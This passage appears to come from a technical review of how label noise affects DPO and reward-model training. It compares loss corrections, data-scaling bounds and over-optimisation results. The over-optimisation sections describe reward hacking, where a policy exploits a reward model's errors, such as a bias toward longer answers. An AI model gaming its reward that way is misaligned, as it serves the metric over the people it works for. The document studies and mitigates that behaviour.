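Ordinary DPO lost only about five points, and the unbiased loss barely helped, even with the true rate of added flips. The sigmoid loss did best of these methods at 40%. Part of its lead existed without added flips, so that part can't come from tolerating them, but it might come from tolerating errors in the original labels.

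Chowdhury and colleagues found a large benefit from the unbiased loss. In their main test, GPT-2 Large had to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true reward, and an average score close to 1 means that nearly all reviews were positive. The researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained the model with each method.

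| Training method | With DPO | With a reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased loss, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The standard deviations are about what we would expect if each review scored either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.88 means that roughly one review in eight was still negative. DPO was also unstable on flipped labels, and its average fell from 0.93 after 200 steps to 0.72 after 400.

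Several differences in design help explain why the two studies disagree:

- *The labels before flipping.* In the film-review test, every original label favoured the more positive review. The unbiased loss therefore had exactly the right flip rate, and with no opposite choices the correct gaps were unlimited. HH-RLHF's labels already contain disagreement and probably some errors, so the rate of added flips isn't the whole error rate.
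- *The quality being judged.* A more positive review always scored higher, which favours methods that push the policy as far as possible in one direction. More of one quality doesn't keep making an answer more helpful.
- *The comparison.* Nishimori and colleagues measured wins against a fixed reference response, and their main results include no win rate for the starting model. If the starting model already beat most HH-RLHF references, a policy that had learned nothing would still do well. Gao and colleagues compared each policy with its starting model, so a policy that had learned nothing would win about half the time.
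- *The KL weight.* Nishimori and colleagues used a β of 0.1, which lets the odds change up to 58 times even with 40% flips. Correcting the shrinkage may matter little when the policy already has this much room to move.

The comparison may also contain an error. Nishimori and colleagues' appendix gives the unbiased loss with a minus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a plus, which would make it a constant multiple of the label-smoothing loss. A proof in the same appendix uses the correct form, so this is probably a misprint, but the result for the unbiased loss needs replicating.

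The PPO results also suggest that shrunken gaps are only part of the problem. Smoothing shrinks the gaps further, yet it raised the average from 0.78 to 0.87, possibly by keeping the reward model from fitting individual flipped labels too closely.

Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on HH-RLHF without adding any flips, assuming a flip rate of 10% for the unbiased loss. Language models judged the results. With Llama 2 7B, the unbiased loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. This order matches how strongly each loss widens the gaps. The unbiased loss may therefore have done better because it moved the policy further, which a lower β might also have achieved. The result doesn't show that 10% of the labels were flipped.

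### How much reward the data can support

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives an upper limit on how much any policy can gain from M comparisons. If the true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the gain in average reward is at most

s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, a larger budget allows a larger gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, the comparisons contain too little information to support a further gain. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL budget by only about 0.69.

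The limit is the same whether judges always choose the better response or follow Bradley–Terry. But the gain the proof guarantees depends on how random the choices are compared with the spread of true rewards, so training on noisy choices may take more data to reach the same gain.

To test this, the researchers treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons it had labelled. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They optimised against the learned reward either by picking the response that scored highest on it from samples of different sizes, or by reweighting the responses according to the formula for the best policy. For each reward model, they recorded the highest true reward achieved at any amount of optimisation.

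The square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in this peak with error-free labels and the smallest reward model. It still explained 95% with the Bradley–Terry labels, 33.6% of which favoured the lower-reward response. A second reward model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

The peak therefore keeps rising with more data even when a third of the labels favour the worse response. But a good fit shows only the shape of that growth, not how much the noise reduced the reward. The reversed labels also followed the Bradley–Terry model, so they didn't shrink the gaps. Even if they had, picking the highest-scoring response depends only on the order of the scores, and choosing the best reweighting strength for each reward model would have cancelled any uniform shrinkage. The result doesn't show how random flips would affect a policy trained at a fixed β.

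### Over-optimisation

A policy can also move too far from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recounts that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found in 2023 that the true reward first rises and then falls as the policy moves away, while the learned reward keeps rising. In this over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the policy produces more and more responses that the reward model overrates.

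Lowering β when gaps have shrunk restores the real preferences, but it also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model favours the longer one by 0.2. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the longer response by 7.4. If the developer halves β, the factor becomes 55.

Flips also make some of those mistakes worse. As Wu flipped more labels, the correlation between reward and response length rose, reaching 0.39 at a flip rate of 50%. Labels flipped at that rate contain no information about preferences, yet longer responses still tended to get higher rewards. A developer who lowered β far enough to get a visible effect from such a reward model would mainly get longer answers.

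Pan and colleagues argue that policy training amplifies errors that a reward model has memorised from noisy labels. Training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the reward model overrates, so it doesn't encounter these errors at random.

Using several reward models can reduce over-optimisation because their accidental errors differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports experiments with small reward models trained on labels with 25% noise. With a single model, over-optimisation was visible by the time the KL divergence reached 150. With an ensemble and a small KL penalty, performance stayed close to its best level over 10,000 steps of PPO. Ensembles also helped at 35% noise.

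An ensemble of reward models can't remove a bias that all its members learned from the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. More varied labels could correct a bias towards long answers if they include pairs in which the shorter answer is better and judges recognise that it is.

Razin and colleagues' results suggest collecting those labels on the policy's own responses. Reward models that ranked UltraFeedback's responses well but the policy's responses poorly tended to cause reward hacking. In their main experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of policy pairs.
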